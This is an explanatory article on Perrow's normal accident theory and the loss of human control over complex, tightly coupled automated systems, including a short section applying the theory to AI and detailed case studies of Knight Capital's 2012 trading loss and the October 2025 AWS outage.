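# Complex, tightly coupled computer systems left to run unattended, and the loss of human control over them

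## What complexity, coupling and human autonomy mean

Banks, government offices, hospitals, shops and software firms all leave part of their decision-making to computers. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or operations, or prepares one that a person usually accepts. A person or an institution nearly always keeps formal authority over the system, but they lose control of it when they can no longer examine, correct or stop it in time to make a difference. Computer scientists have worried about this since at least 1960. Sociologists came to the same concern by studying accidents in power stations, chemical plants and aircraft. The terms "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling", which now shape much of the discussion, come from their work.

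### Perrow's two dimensions

In 1979 more than half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on the case in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together the four produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. About two hours passed before a newcomer to the control room saw what was happening. If no one had, the whole core could have melted.

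A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. This tends to arise where parts sit close together, one component serves several others, processes feed back on themselves, or operators must infer the system's state from indirect readings. For example, a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another links two otherwise unrelated stages. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on an American patient-safety site, a system is complex in this sense when no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do.

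Tight coupling is a lack of slack between a system's parts, so a change in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. The process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method works. There are few spare staff or supplies, and the only buffers are those the designers planned. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause the process, change the order of the steps or improvise a substitute.

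The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations. The examples below, and their places, come from Perrow's own chart.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A railway. A stopped train soon holds up those behind it, but everyone can see why. | An aircraft. Small faults can combine in unforeseen ways, and the crew cannot pause the flight to think. |
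| **Loose coupling** | A post office. If one counter closes, the queue moves to the next and the letters wait. | A university. People affect one another in all sorts of unplanned ways, but a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can retract a bad decision. |

Perrow argues that in systems in the top right cell, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that defeats the safeguards. He calls the result a system accident, or a "normal" one, because it arises from the nature of the system, though it may be very rare. Adding alarms and backups does not solve the problem, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. Other safety researchers dispute that such accidents are unavoidable, and *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls the theory unnecessarily pessimistic.

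Perrow's theory covers fewer accidents than readers often assume. In the pure case, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong. Perrow excludes Chernobyl, the chemical disaster at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He attributes most accidents to preventable component failures. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since pressure to produce more and faster multiplies the small failures that can then combine. But a bad failure in a large computer system is not necessarily an example of the theory, because negligence may explain the whole event if someone ignored a plain warning.

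The theory also implies a conflict over who should have the power to intervene. Tight coupling favours central command, because the process is fast and only people at the top see all of it, but complexity favours the people closest to the work, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once, and saw no clear solution except a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency.

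### Why examination falls behind

People who examine a growing system fall behind because the number of possible pairs of parts grows faster than the number of parts. In a system with n parts, each part can pair with n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, where dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a system with ten times the parts has 110 times the pairs. Adding one more part to the hundred creates another hundred pairs.

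The number of possible groups grows much faster when the groups are larger. The Three Mile Island accident took four failures at once. Ten parts contain 210 groups of four, while a hundred parts contain 3,921,225. An engineer who spent one minute on each of those, working day and night, would need about seven and a half years. Counting groups of every size, a hundred parts contain roughly 2 to the power of 100, which is more than a one followed by thirty zeros and too many for any computer ever to check.

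These figures count possible interactions, most of which never happen. Much of good engineering is preventing them. A production line with a hundred stations, for example, has only 99 connections between neighbours, and a fault at station 40 will not appear without warning at station 90. Unwanted interactions are harder to prevent in software, because two programs that read and write the same database can affect each other even if the design drawing shows no line between them. But the figures also leave out the order of events and the many states a single part can be in, both of which would make them larger.

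In 1962, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon defined a complex system as one in which someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily work out how the whole will behave. Testing each part separately is therefore not enough to test the system. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) takes Simon's definition as its starting point.

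Whether anyone "understands" a system also depends on who is asking and why. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the example of an airline reservation system that may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Many people in an organisation can therefore be comfortable with a program even though none of them could say what a change to it would do.

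### Set-and-forget deployment

Set-and-forget deployment means putting a system into use after an initial approval, with no effective plan to check it again or stop it. A review procedure that nobody follows does not count as an effective plan. Automation alone does not make a deployment set-and-forget. A passenger lift runs all day without an attendant, but an inspector examines it at fixed intervals, an alarm button connects passengers to someone, and a technician has the authority to shut it down. For a decision system, the equivalents would be regular comparison of its output with independent evidence, a named person who can halt it, and review triggers, which are events or measurements, set in advance, that oblige the organisation to look at the system again.

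The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, described a case of pure neglect in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The owner of the bottle factory was ruined because he had set the wrong target and had no way of finding out. Complexity and speed were not to blame, since bottle production is very linear and six months is a long time. Anyone who blames complexity for a loss of control first has to rule out this more ordinary explanation.

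### Whose autonomy

Human autonomy is people's ability to make and revise their own decisions. An automated system can affect three groups of people, and writers on the subject do not always say which group they mean.

Human autonomy here includes that of the operators who run the system or work with its output, the people it makes decisions about, and the institutions that use it. The crew at Three Mile Island had full authority over the controls and used it, but they relied on readings that hid the state of the reactor. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) mentions an applicant in India who starved after an automated system denied them food rations. Such a person needs a reason, a way to contest the decision and someone who will listen. For an institution, suppose a tax office wants to change how it assesses claims but drops the idea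 because only its supplier can alter the program. The office no longer controls its own policy, even if every clerk there is as free as before.

A change that helps one group can harm another. An agency that automates its casework can handle more claims and apply its policy more uniformly, but its clerks lose discretion and its claimants lose the chance to explain themselves. Giving clerks the right to overrule the computer also does little to help a claimant whose objection never reaches a clerk.

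In 2017 a committee working under the engineers' association IEEE published a statement on "maintaining human autonomy" in the IEEE Global Initiative's *Classical Ethics in A/IS*. The statement records the opinions of the committee's members and is not a position of IEEE. The committee worried that systems could gradually influence people through feedback loops, in which a system's output alters the data or behaviour it later responds to. Its example is autocomplete in Google's search engine. A user types a word, the program suggests ways to continue, and the user often ends up looking for something other than what they first had in mind. The suggestions help to form the user's choice without forbidding anything.

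The committee then cautioned against dystopian assumptions. It argued that thinking only in negative terms presupposes how machines and people will interact, and that the evidence may not support this. The warning is fair and applies to the autocomplete example, because a suggestion may also help people find what they could not put into words. The statement cites no measurement either way.

The IEEE Global Initiative is less convincing when it holds that the behaviour of algorithms rests solely in their design, and that designer and user share responsibility. Perrow argued that parts can interact in ways no designer chose. The Initiative also concedes that users often do not know when an algorithm is dealing with them, and it is hard to see how they could share responsibility for an encounter they are unaware of. The committee recommended considering during design where a system may dissolve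 human autonomy, and teaching ethics from school to university. Neither recommendation would help an organisation decide what to do about a system already in use.

### The argument for a loss of control

The ideas so far fit together into an argument with four premises.

1. Nobody can examine every way in which a complex system may behave.
2. Tight coupling shortens the time to intervene, that is, the time between the first sign of a fault and the point at which serious harm can no longer be prevented.
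3. A system that runs on unattended meets conditions that nobody reviewed. Its inputs change, or the relation it learned no longer holds, or people start to use it differently. Engineers call such changes drift, and they make earlier tests unreliable.
4. Those who rely on the system lose the skills and the alternatives they would need to do without it.

The conclusion is that decisions which are formally theirs slip out of their control.

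Most of these ideas are older than the systems people now apply them to. Wiener argued that even if people could in principle understand any machine they built, they might do so only long after it had finished its task. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall in time to think about it but too late to brake still hits it. He was responding to a reassuring belief of his day, that nothing comes out of a machine that someone did not put in, so its makers can always interfere with it. Programs that played draughts (checkers) gave him a small but real counterexample. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, such a program could beat the person who had written it, using tactics that person had not foreseen.

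Wiener distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing that one should. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because the brain gets no feedback about the body's position. Similarly, Wiener wrote of a machine too fast for its owners, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". People have to notice a fault, understand it and act, all in less than the time available to intervene. If serious harm becomes inevitable ten minutes after the first alarm, and the staff take two minutes to notice, twenty to work out what is wrong and one to turn the machine off, they will be too late. An instant off switch would cut their response only from 23 minutes to 22.

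Wiener's remedy was to be quite sure, before starting a machine that one cannot interrupt, that the purpose put into it is the purpose one really has. This requires a lot of foresight, and it does not address drift, since a purpose that is right on the first day can be wrong a year later. Apart from the draughts programs, his evidence consisted of analogies and fables. He had no case in which owners had lost control of a working industrial system in this way.

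Wiener thought understanding came late, but Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, thought it might never come. Weizenbaum (1976), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, observed that a program follows its rules perfectly, yet those rules can make up a world of virtually unlimited complexity. Programmers can also build a large system without a plan or a grasp of the problem's deeper structure, much as people can throw up a house or a city. Then only the system's author, if anyone, understands how its parts fit together. Similar complaints were still being made in 2016, when magazines announced that machine learning was producing systems nobody fully understood. An essay in Eurozine remarked that this implied people had fully understood the earlier ones.

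Weizenbaum also supplied much of the premise about dependence. *Eliza's world* quotes a passage from the same 1976 book in which he says that a computer becomes indispensable once people have built it into so many vital parts of an organisation that removing it would fatally damage the whole. He admitted that this was close to a tautology. Still, it describes a dependence that an approval before launch will not reveal, because the old way of working is usually still in place then.

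Rosenberg, whose thesis Weizenbaum supervised, wrote that an operator who cannot trace how the computer reached a result can either redo the calculation by hand or accept what the screen shows. Few have time to redo it, so they trust the machine, whether or not it is reliable. (Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence automation bias.) This also weakens responsibility. The thesis quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint that nobody is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which leaves no basis for challenging it. This harms people who want to appeal against a decision even more than it harms operators.

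The argument's premise that nobody can examine everything is close to a mathematical fact, but its defenders sometimes infer too much from it. The combination that caused a particular failure may have been the first one a competent tester would try. Whether the premise about coupling holds depends on design, since engineers can build in a delay or limit how far a fault spreads. Drift and dependence are matters of degree, and an organisation can hold both in check if it keeps measuring its system and keeps its staff in practice, though this takes resources.

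A failure therefore supports the argument if diligent people with ordinary resources would have missed the fault or found it too late. It counts against the argument if the warning was clear, the defect was known and there was ample time to act, because those facts point to neglect, however complex the software was. Mixed cases are likely to be common, since complexity can be both an honest reason to postpone an examination and a convenient excuse.

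### Perrow's scheme applied to artificial intelligence

Bianchi and two colleagues, from Stanford and Bocconi universities, made an early attempt to place artificial intelligence (AI) on Perrow's chart in an essay submitted in September 2022. They had no doubt that AI was complex. Older translation software worked in separate stages, and engineers could check the result of each stage before the next began. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checkpoints.

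They were more cautious about coupling. "Currently, AI models are not tightly coupled", they wrote, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and cited a conference panellist who had proposed connecting a language model to a self-driving car. They were slightly inconsistent on this point, since elsewhere in the essay they described voice assistants as tightly coupled to credit cards and outside applications, and mentioned children who had used one to order toys without their parents' knowledge.

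Bianchi and colleagues added two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, whereas few can build a reactor, so the possible points of failure are spread across the world. Incompleteness means that a model works only up to some level of accuracy and may do worse on data unlike the data its makers tested it on. They also noted that a faster machine makes more mistakes than a person even if its error rate is no higher. At an error rate of one per cent, a clerk who decides 50 cases a day makes a mistake every other day, while a program that decides 50,000 makes 500 a day.

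Their remedy for the talking car was to loosen the coupling with a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation. This restores some time to intervene, if the driver reads the question. It would help little with decisions that have to take effect within a second.

The essay claims more support from Perrow than his text provides. It presents Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as he had outlined, but he did not count it as a system accident. Bianchi and colleagues made more restrained claims about AI. They expected no fatal risks from it any time soon, and they wrote that AI systems could not yet take on, by themselves, tasks nobody had designed them for.

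That description no longer fits, because connections that were still uncommon in 2022 have multiplied. Kolt and colleagues (2025) describe autonomous agents, programs that pursue complex goals on a user's behalf and that companies increasingly build into other systems. Many products are now built on the same few foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular uses, so a small defect in one model can appear in every product built on it at once. Developers also use models to evaluate the safety of other models, and train new models on text that earlier ones produced.

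Kolt and colleagues conclude that manual human oversight may not work at this scale, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. But by Perrow's reasoning, an automated overseer adds complexity, because it is another part with its own interactions. Kolt and colleagues also warn that regulators can stop a harm early on, when they know little about it, but may no longer be able to by the time they know enough. Their evidence is largely analogy with power cuts, pandemics and financial markets, and they say only that cascades of this kind could arise in AI and perhaps already do. They think a system that runs in a closed environment, with few connections to anything else, probably poses a much smaller risk.

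## Knight Capital, 2012: old code and unread warnings

Stock-trading programs operate in a very open environment. They send orders straight to the exchanges, where other firms' programs respond, sometimes within millionths of a second. On 1 August 2012 a fault in one such program cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight took orders from big retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade (AP, 2013), and it accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, reconstructed the failure in the order that settled its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

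### Parent orders, child orders and the eighth server

The program at fault was SMARS, a router that received customers' orders from Knight's other systems and sent them to exchanges and similar venues. A router often has to split a large order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders because no single venue has enough shares on offer. If a customer wants 10,000 shares and one exchange has 300 at a good price, the router sends a child order for 300 there and others elsewhere. The router has to keep count of the shares bought so far, or it will go on buying after the customer has all 10,000.

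SMARS had once used a function named Power Peg, which included such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's sequence, which disabled the count inside Power Peg. Knight did not retest the function after the change, so it did not discover that Power Peg would no longer stop if it ran again.

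Power Peg ran again seven years later. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012, and the SEC had approved it only on 3 July. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part, and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had formerly switched Power Peg on. Knight planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new function. From 27 July it installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one.

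On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. The server sent child orders, the market filled them, and the server kept sending more because the count that should have stopped it was gone. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy in 80 of the companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in the other 74. Knight lost $460 million on these positions.

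In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over ten per cent. Other people who traded those shares during the 45 minutes got a better or worse price than they otherwise would have, and had no way of knowing why.

### The harm rate and human reaction time

The harm rate is the damage a fault does for each minute it continues. Knight traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes, or about 8.8 million a minute and 147,000 a second. Its unwanted positions, long and short combined, grew by about $148 million a minute, and its eventual loss came to around $10 million a minute. These are averages, and the true pace probably varied. The loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed those positions.

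If a very good team had taken one minute to notice the fault, five to find its cause and one to shut the router down, Knight would still have lost about $70 million at the average pace. In those seven minutes, it would have traded 62 million shares and built up positions of about $1 billion. Benefits Canada, a trade magazine, relays an anecdote about an American trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, which would have left staff almost no time to respond.

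*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews with people in the markets. It concludes that the fastest programs react in microseconds or even nanoseconds, which leaves little room for anyone to step in. This is true of a single exchange between two programs, but it explains less about Knight, whose staff had 45 minutes in which they could have acted, although the speed of trading made each minute very expensive.

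### Why people did not stop it

The first warnings came at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had also received some orders for pre-market trading, and an internal system began sending staff e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Anyone who did would also have had to recognise the name of a function that had been out of use for nine years. But the messages did name the faulty part, and nobody consulted them later that morning when the whole technology team was looking for it.

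Senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up at the opening in an account that Knight used, among other things, for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. They were watching PMON, a monitoring screen that showed positions only after the trades had taken place. PMON did not display each account's limit, so the person watching had to remember it. It raised no alarms, and in heavy trading it ran late and showed inaccurate figures. The account had a limit of $2 million, which Knight passed in less than a second at the average pace, but this triggered no response because no automatic control was tied to the limit.

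Late information was also a problem elsewhere in the industry. The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that some exchanges sent firms records of their completed trades almost at once, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day.

Knight's staff took much longer to diagnose the problem than to notice it. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly see which system was producing them. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left the technology team to look for the fault while the router was still trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a mistake similar to one made by the operators at Three Mile Island. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software faults, but here the new code was the only thing keeping the flag from starting Power Peg.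 Once it was gone, incoming orders activated the old function on those servers as well.

The team could have stopped the router before diagnosing the fault, and senior staff had reason to suspect within minutes that it should be stopped. Knight had no rule telling staff to disconnect a router that behaved like this before investigating. Such a rule would have removed diagnosis, the slowest step, from the response.

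Disconnecting would have interrupted good orders along with bad ones. When the software engineer John Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with a 2015 trading halt at the New York Stock Exchange, he raised the subject of "sacrifice decisions", in which people give up one goal to protect a more important one. Such a decision is easier if someone with authority has made it in advance.

### Neglect or unavoidable complexity

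Knight's failure resembles a Perrow accident in several ways. Two changes made seven years apart interacted in a way nobody had planned, the instruments were misleading, and the process kept running. Min and Borch include such collapses among the accidents that tightly coupled, complex markets are prone to. But ordinary controls could have prevented or shortened the failure at almost every stage.

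| Stage | Missing control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2005 | Deleting Power Peg, or retesting it after the count moved | No faulty function left for the flag to start |
| 27 to 31 July 2012 | A second technician's check of all eight servers | Discovery of the missed server before the launch |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | Error e-mails that reached the staff as alarms | Up to 89 minutes to repair or withdraw the code |
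| First seconds of trading | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it, or a capital limit that blocks further orders | An automatic stop |
| The minutes after that | A rule for disconnecting the router | A shorter failure, though still an expensive one |

Having a second technician check the installation would have been the least expensive safeguard in the table. That person could have seen that one of the eight servers had different code without understanding the whole trading platform. Written procedures for installing software existed in other groups at Knight, but not in the router's group.

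The lack of a capital limit connected to the router is the strongest evidence of neglect, because such a limit would have worked whatever the cause. If Knight had set a firm-wide limit of $100 million on unwanted positions, the router would have reached it in about 41 seconds at its average pace. The loss would have been about $7 million, assuming it grew in proportion to the positions. Knight was capable of building such a control, since one of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a set amount.

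Allspaw objects to reading the case this way. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, he argues that the SEC's order cannot serve as a post-mortem. He later blamed hindsight for much of the commentary on what Knight "should have" done. *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy* (Moore, Morris and Sim, 1998) uses experiments to examine a related mistake. It argues that people who imagine an accident turning out differently tend to change some human action, and then try to correct the employees instead of their surroundings.

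The objection is sound for parts of the table. It is easy now to pick 97 e-mails out of everything that arrived that morning, and in 2005 a programmer had little reason to test a function nobody used. Blaming the technician who missed a server would be the mistake Moore and his co-authors describe. But criticizing the missing limit does not depend on hindsight, because a federal rule already required one and nobody had to foresee Power Peg to see the need for it.

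Knight's compliance staff assessed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and reviewed them periodically afterwards, but the router was still left to run unattended. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned, and they disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to record that it existed.

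An earlier accident had also given Knight a good reason to re-examine its systems. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated false price quotes that Monday morning. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, about as much as it lost every 44 seconds, on average, in the August 2012 accident. Knight changed the controls on that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

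Neglect let the fault reach the market and continue, and speed made the loss so large. Complexity played a smaller part, mainly by confusing the people trying to find the cause.

### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted the rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and all of it had been binding for at least eight months when Knight failed. It requires a broker with direct access to the markets to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which is a weaker claim. The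 SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, roughly what it had lost in 70 seconds of trading. The SEC also censured the firm and made it hire an independent consultant to examine its software and controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. By then Knight's parent company had merged with a competitor.

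The rule does not appear to have changed in substance since. SEC staff interpreted it in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) without amending it. eCFR's *Title 17*, the online edition of the federal regulations, still listed it under the same number and title in July 2026. The SEC (2026) proposed abolishing two other trading rules that June, but not this one.

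It is less clear how well firms comply. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that supervises American brokers, lists firms' recent failings without counting them. Some firms had no reasonable limits on orders before they reached the market. Others relied on a supplier's controls without understanding how they worked, or exempted certain types of order from their price checks. Knight had a similar exemption. It capped how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the cap did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and the 212 orders were among these.

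### Automatic limits and halts

Automatic controls in trading act at different points. A hard block stops an order before it reaches the market, without needing anyone's approval. A soft block holds the order until a member of staff decides whether to release it, so it depends on that person's judgment. FINRA recommends that staff write down their reasons and that a supervisor check them. A kill switch cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once, and the trading firms that Min and Borch studied generally had one. Exchanges also use circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone when prices move too far too fast.

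Hard blocks suit a case like Knight's, where one firm's program is plainly sending orders it should not. They need upkeep, because a limit that suited last year's business may be far too high or low for this year's. FINRA advises firms to test regularly that their hard blocks trigger.

Halts are harder to judge when many firms' programs are reacting to one another. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour. A large automated sale of futures, contracts tied to the future level of share prices, had prompted other programs to sell. Many firms' programs then stopped trading, as they were designed to do when data looked unreliable. This protected each firm but left the market with fewer buyers, and prices fell further. Trading halts at the New York Stock Exchange did not calm the market. Prices recovered after the Chicago futures exchange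 stopped all trading for five seconds.

Min and Borch conclude that safe practice inside each firm can make the market as a whole less stable, and that regulators must also deal with the connections between firms. US regulators strengthened the circuit breakers after 2010, and in 2014 the SEC added a regulation on the reliability of the markets' technology. But in October of that year, the price of US government bonds rose sharply for six minutes and fell back over the next six, for no apparent reason.

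## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Connections between organisations matter just as much in cloud computing, where companies rent servers and databases from a few large suppliers instead of running their own. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in a single internet address record at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, set off a disruption of most of its services in Northern Virginia, its most popular region according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, although engineers corrected the record within the first three. The main source is the company's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), which describes the machinery in detail but not what staff had known or discussed beforehand.

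### How the address became empty

Computers find one another on the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which programs use to look up the numerical address for a name. The record that failed belonged to DynamoDB, a database that AWS sells to customers and uses inside many of its own services. DynamoDB sits behind many load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, and its DNS records have to point to balancers that are working and have spare capacity. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of these records, so it leaves updating them to software.

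A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the balancers each address should lead to and their shares of the traffic. Other programs, the DNS Enactors, carry out the plans by changing the DNS records. Three Enactors run independently, one in each of three zones in the region, so that updates continue if one goes down.

Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the addresses one by one, retrying if another Enactor is updating the same address. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than the one it just applied. On 19 October these steps combined as follows (the plan numbers are invented).

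1. One Enactor checked plan 10, found it newer than plan 9 and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on writing new plans and reached plan 50.
3. A faster Enactor picked up plan 50, applied it to every address and started its clean-up.
4. Just then, the delayed Enactor got to DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote plan 10 over plan 50. Its check was out of date by now, but it had no instruction to check again.
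5. The clean-up deleted plan 10 for being forty generations old. Since plan 10 was now in force at the main address, every numerical address vanished from that record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, and a person had to repair it.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which separate programs happen to act. For example, two booking programs may both find one seat left on a flight, and both sell it. Race conditions are hard to find by testing because the programs may run in a harmless order thousands of times before they run in a harmful one. Either half of AWS's fault would probably have done little damage alone. The next plan would have replaced the outdated one, and deleting an old plan is harmless when no address is using it.

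### From the database to the servers and load balancers

New connections to DynamoDB began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific time. AWS divides the disruption into three overlapping periods.

| Pacific time, 19 to 20 October | What failed | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | New connections to DynamoDB | The empty address record |
| 2:25 am to 10:36 am, with some faults until 1:50 pm | Launches of new servers, and the network connections of servers just launched | Expired leases, then a backlog of network settings |
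| 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Connections through some load balancers | Failed health checks on equipment that was working |

Engineers traced the problem to the DNS record in 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 am, but about four-fifths of the disruption came after that.

Much of the delay arose in EC2, the service through which customers rent servers, where launches had been failing since 11:48 pm. For each physical machine, a program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease, a time-limited record that it manages the machine. To renew the lease, the program has to complete a check on the machine every few minutes, and the check depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the checks failed and the leases gradually ran out. Servers that customers had already started kept running, but EC2 would not start a new one on a machine without a lease.

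When the database came back, the manager began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Suppose such a program can complete 100 leases a minute and each attempt times out after ten minutes. It would clear a queue of 500 in five minutes, but a queue of 50,000 would take more than eight hours. Most attempts would expire while they waited, and the program would spend its time on work it had to repeat. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Repairing the database could not end it, because failed attempts kept refilling the queue.

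AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several other measures, then at 4:14 am began limiting incoming requests and restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am, but Network Manager, the program that sends network settings to servers, still had a backlog of servers that customers had launched or shut down in the meantime. It did not catch up until 10:36 am.

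The same backlog affected the load balancers. A health-check system tests them and the servers behind them, and removes whatever fails. It was now testing new servers before their network settings had fully arrived, so working equipment would fail one test, pass the next, and move in and out of service. The extra load slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic measure that withdrew capacity from whole zones. Some applications were left with too little equipment to carry their traffic.

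Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, took the longest to recover. Its software replaces a server when the server's credentials expire, but EC2 could not supply replacements, so the affected databases stayed unavailable. Staff finished restoring them at 4:05 am on 21 October, 28 hours after the first fault.

### Repairs by hand

Engineers had to intervene by hand at almost every stage. They made temporary repairs so that some internal services, including tools needed for the rest of the recovery, could reach the database, and then restored the DNS records. They limited requests, restarted the lease managers, reduced the load on Network Manager, and later lifted the limits step by step.

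AWS also switched off some of its automation. At 9:36 am it disabled the automatic measure that was withdrawing load balancers, which brought all the healthy equipment back into service and ended the connection errors. It turned the measure back on at 2:09 pm, after EC2 recovered. AWS then switched off the DNS Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the race condition and add safeguards before using them again. AWS describes such automation as crucial, but it could evidently manage without these systems for a time.

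A kill switch is useful only if the system is safe to turn off. At Knight Capital, disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses, along with some good orders. Engineers at AWS had no equivalent, because the harm was that the database was unavailable.

### Perrow's claim and the charge that nothing could refute it

Perrow held that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The AWS outage fits this description far better than Knight's failure does. AWS mentions no warning that staff ignored. Each program followed its instructions, nobody had planned the combination, and nobody could have intervened between the overwriting and the deletion.

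Ignored warnings are common in other disasters. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people often mistake catastrophes for freak accidents when the hazards were well known and nobody acted on them. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software, describes a Patriot battery that failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the 1991 Gulf War. A timing error in the Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew this and had already written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The article concludes that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, despite the system's complexity. Amazon's account of the outage does not show whether anyone at AWS knew about the race condition beforehand.

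One outage cannot show that an outage was bound to happen. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that Perrow's claim is difficult to test, because no accident-free record, however long, rules out a normal accident in the future. An outage therefore counts in the theory's favour, but a decade without one does not count against it.

The best reply for Perrow's defenders is to drop the claim that these accidents are inevitable and argue only that complex, tightly coupled systems have more of them than other systems do. Testing that prediction requires a way to classify systems that doesn't depend on their accident records. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have placed some systems on his chart according to how often they had accidents. He thought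 that researchers would have to test the scheme on new systems, with more rigorous concepts.

Leveson and colleagues think the accident record already counts against Perrow. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airlines had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining, which is relatively low on his chart, has always been very dangerous. But these records cover all accidents, and Perrow attributed most accidents to simpler causes than unforeseen interactions.

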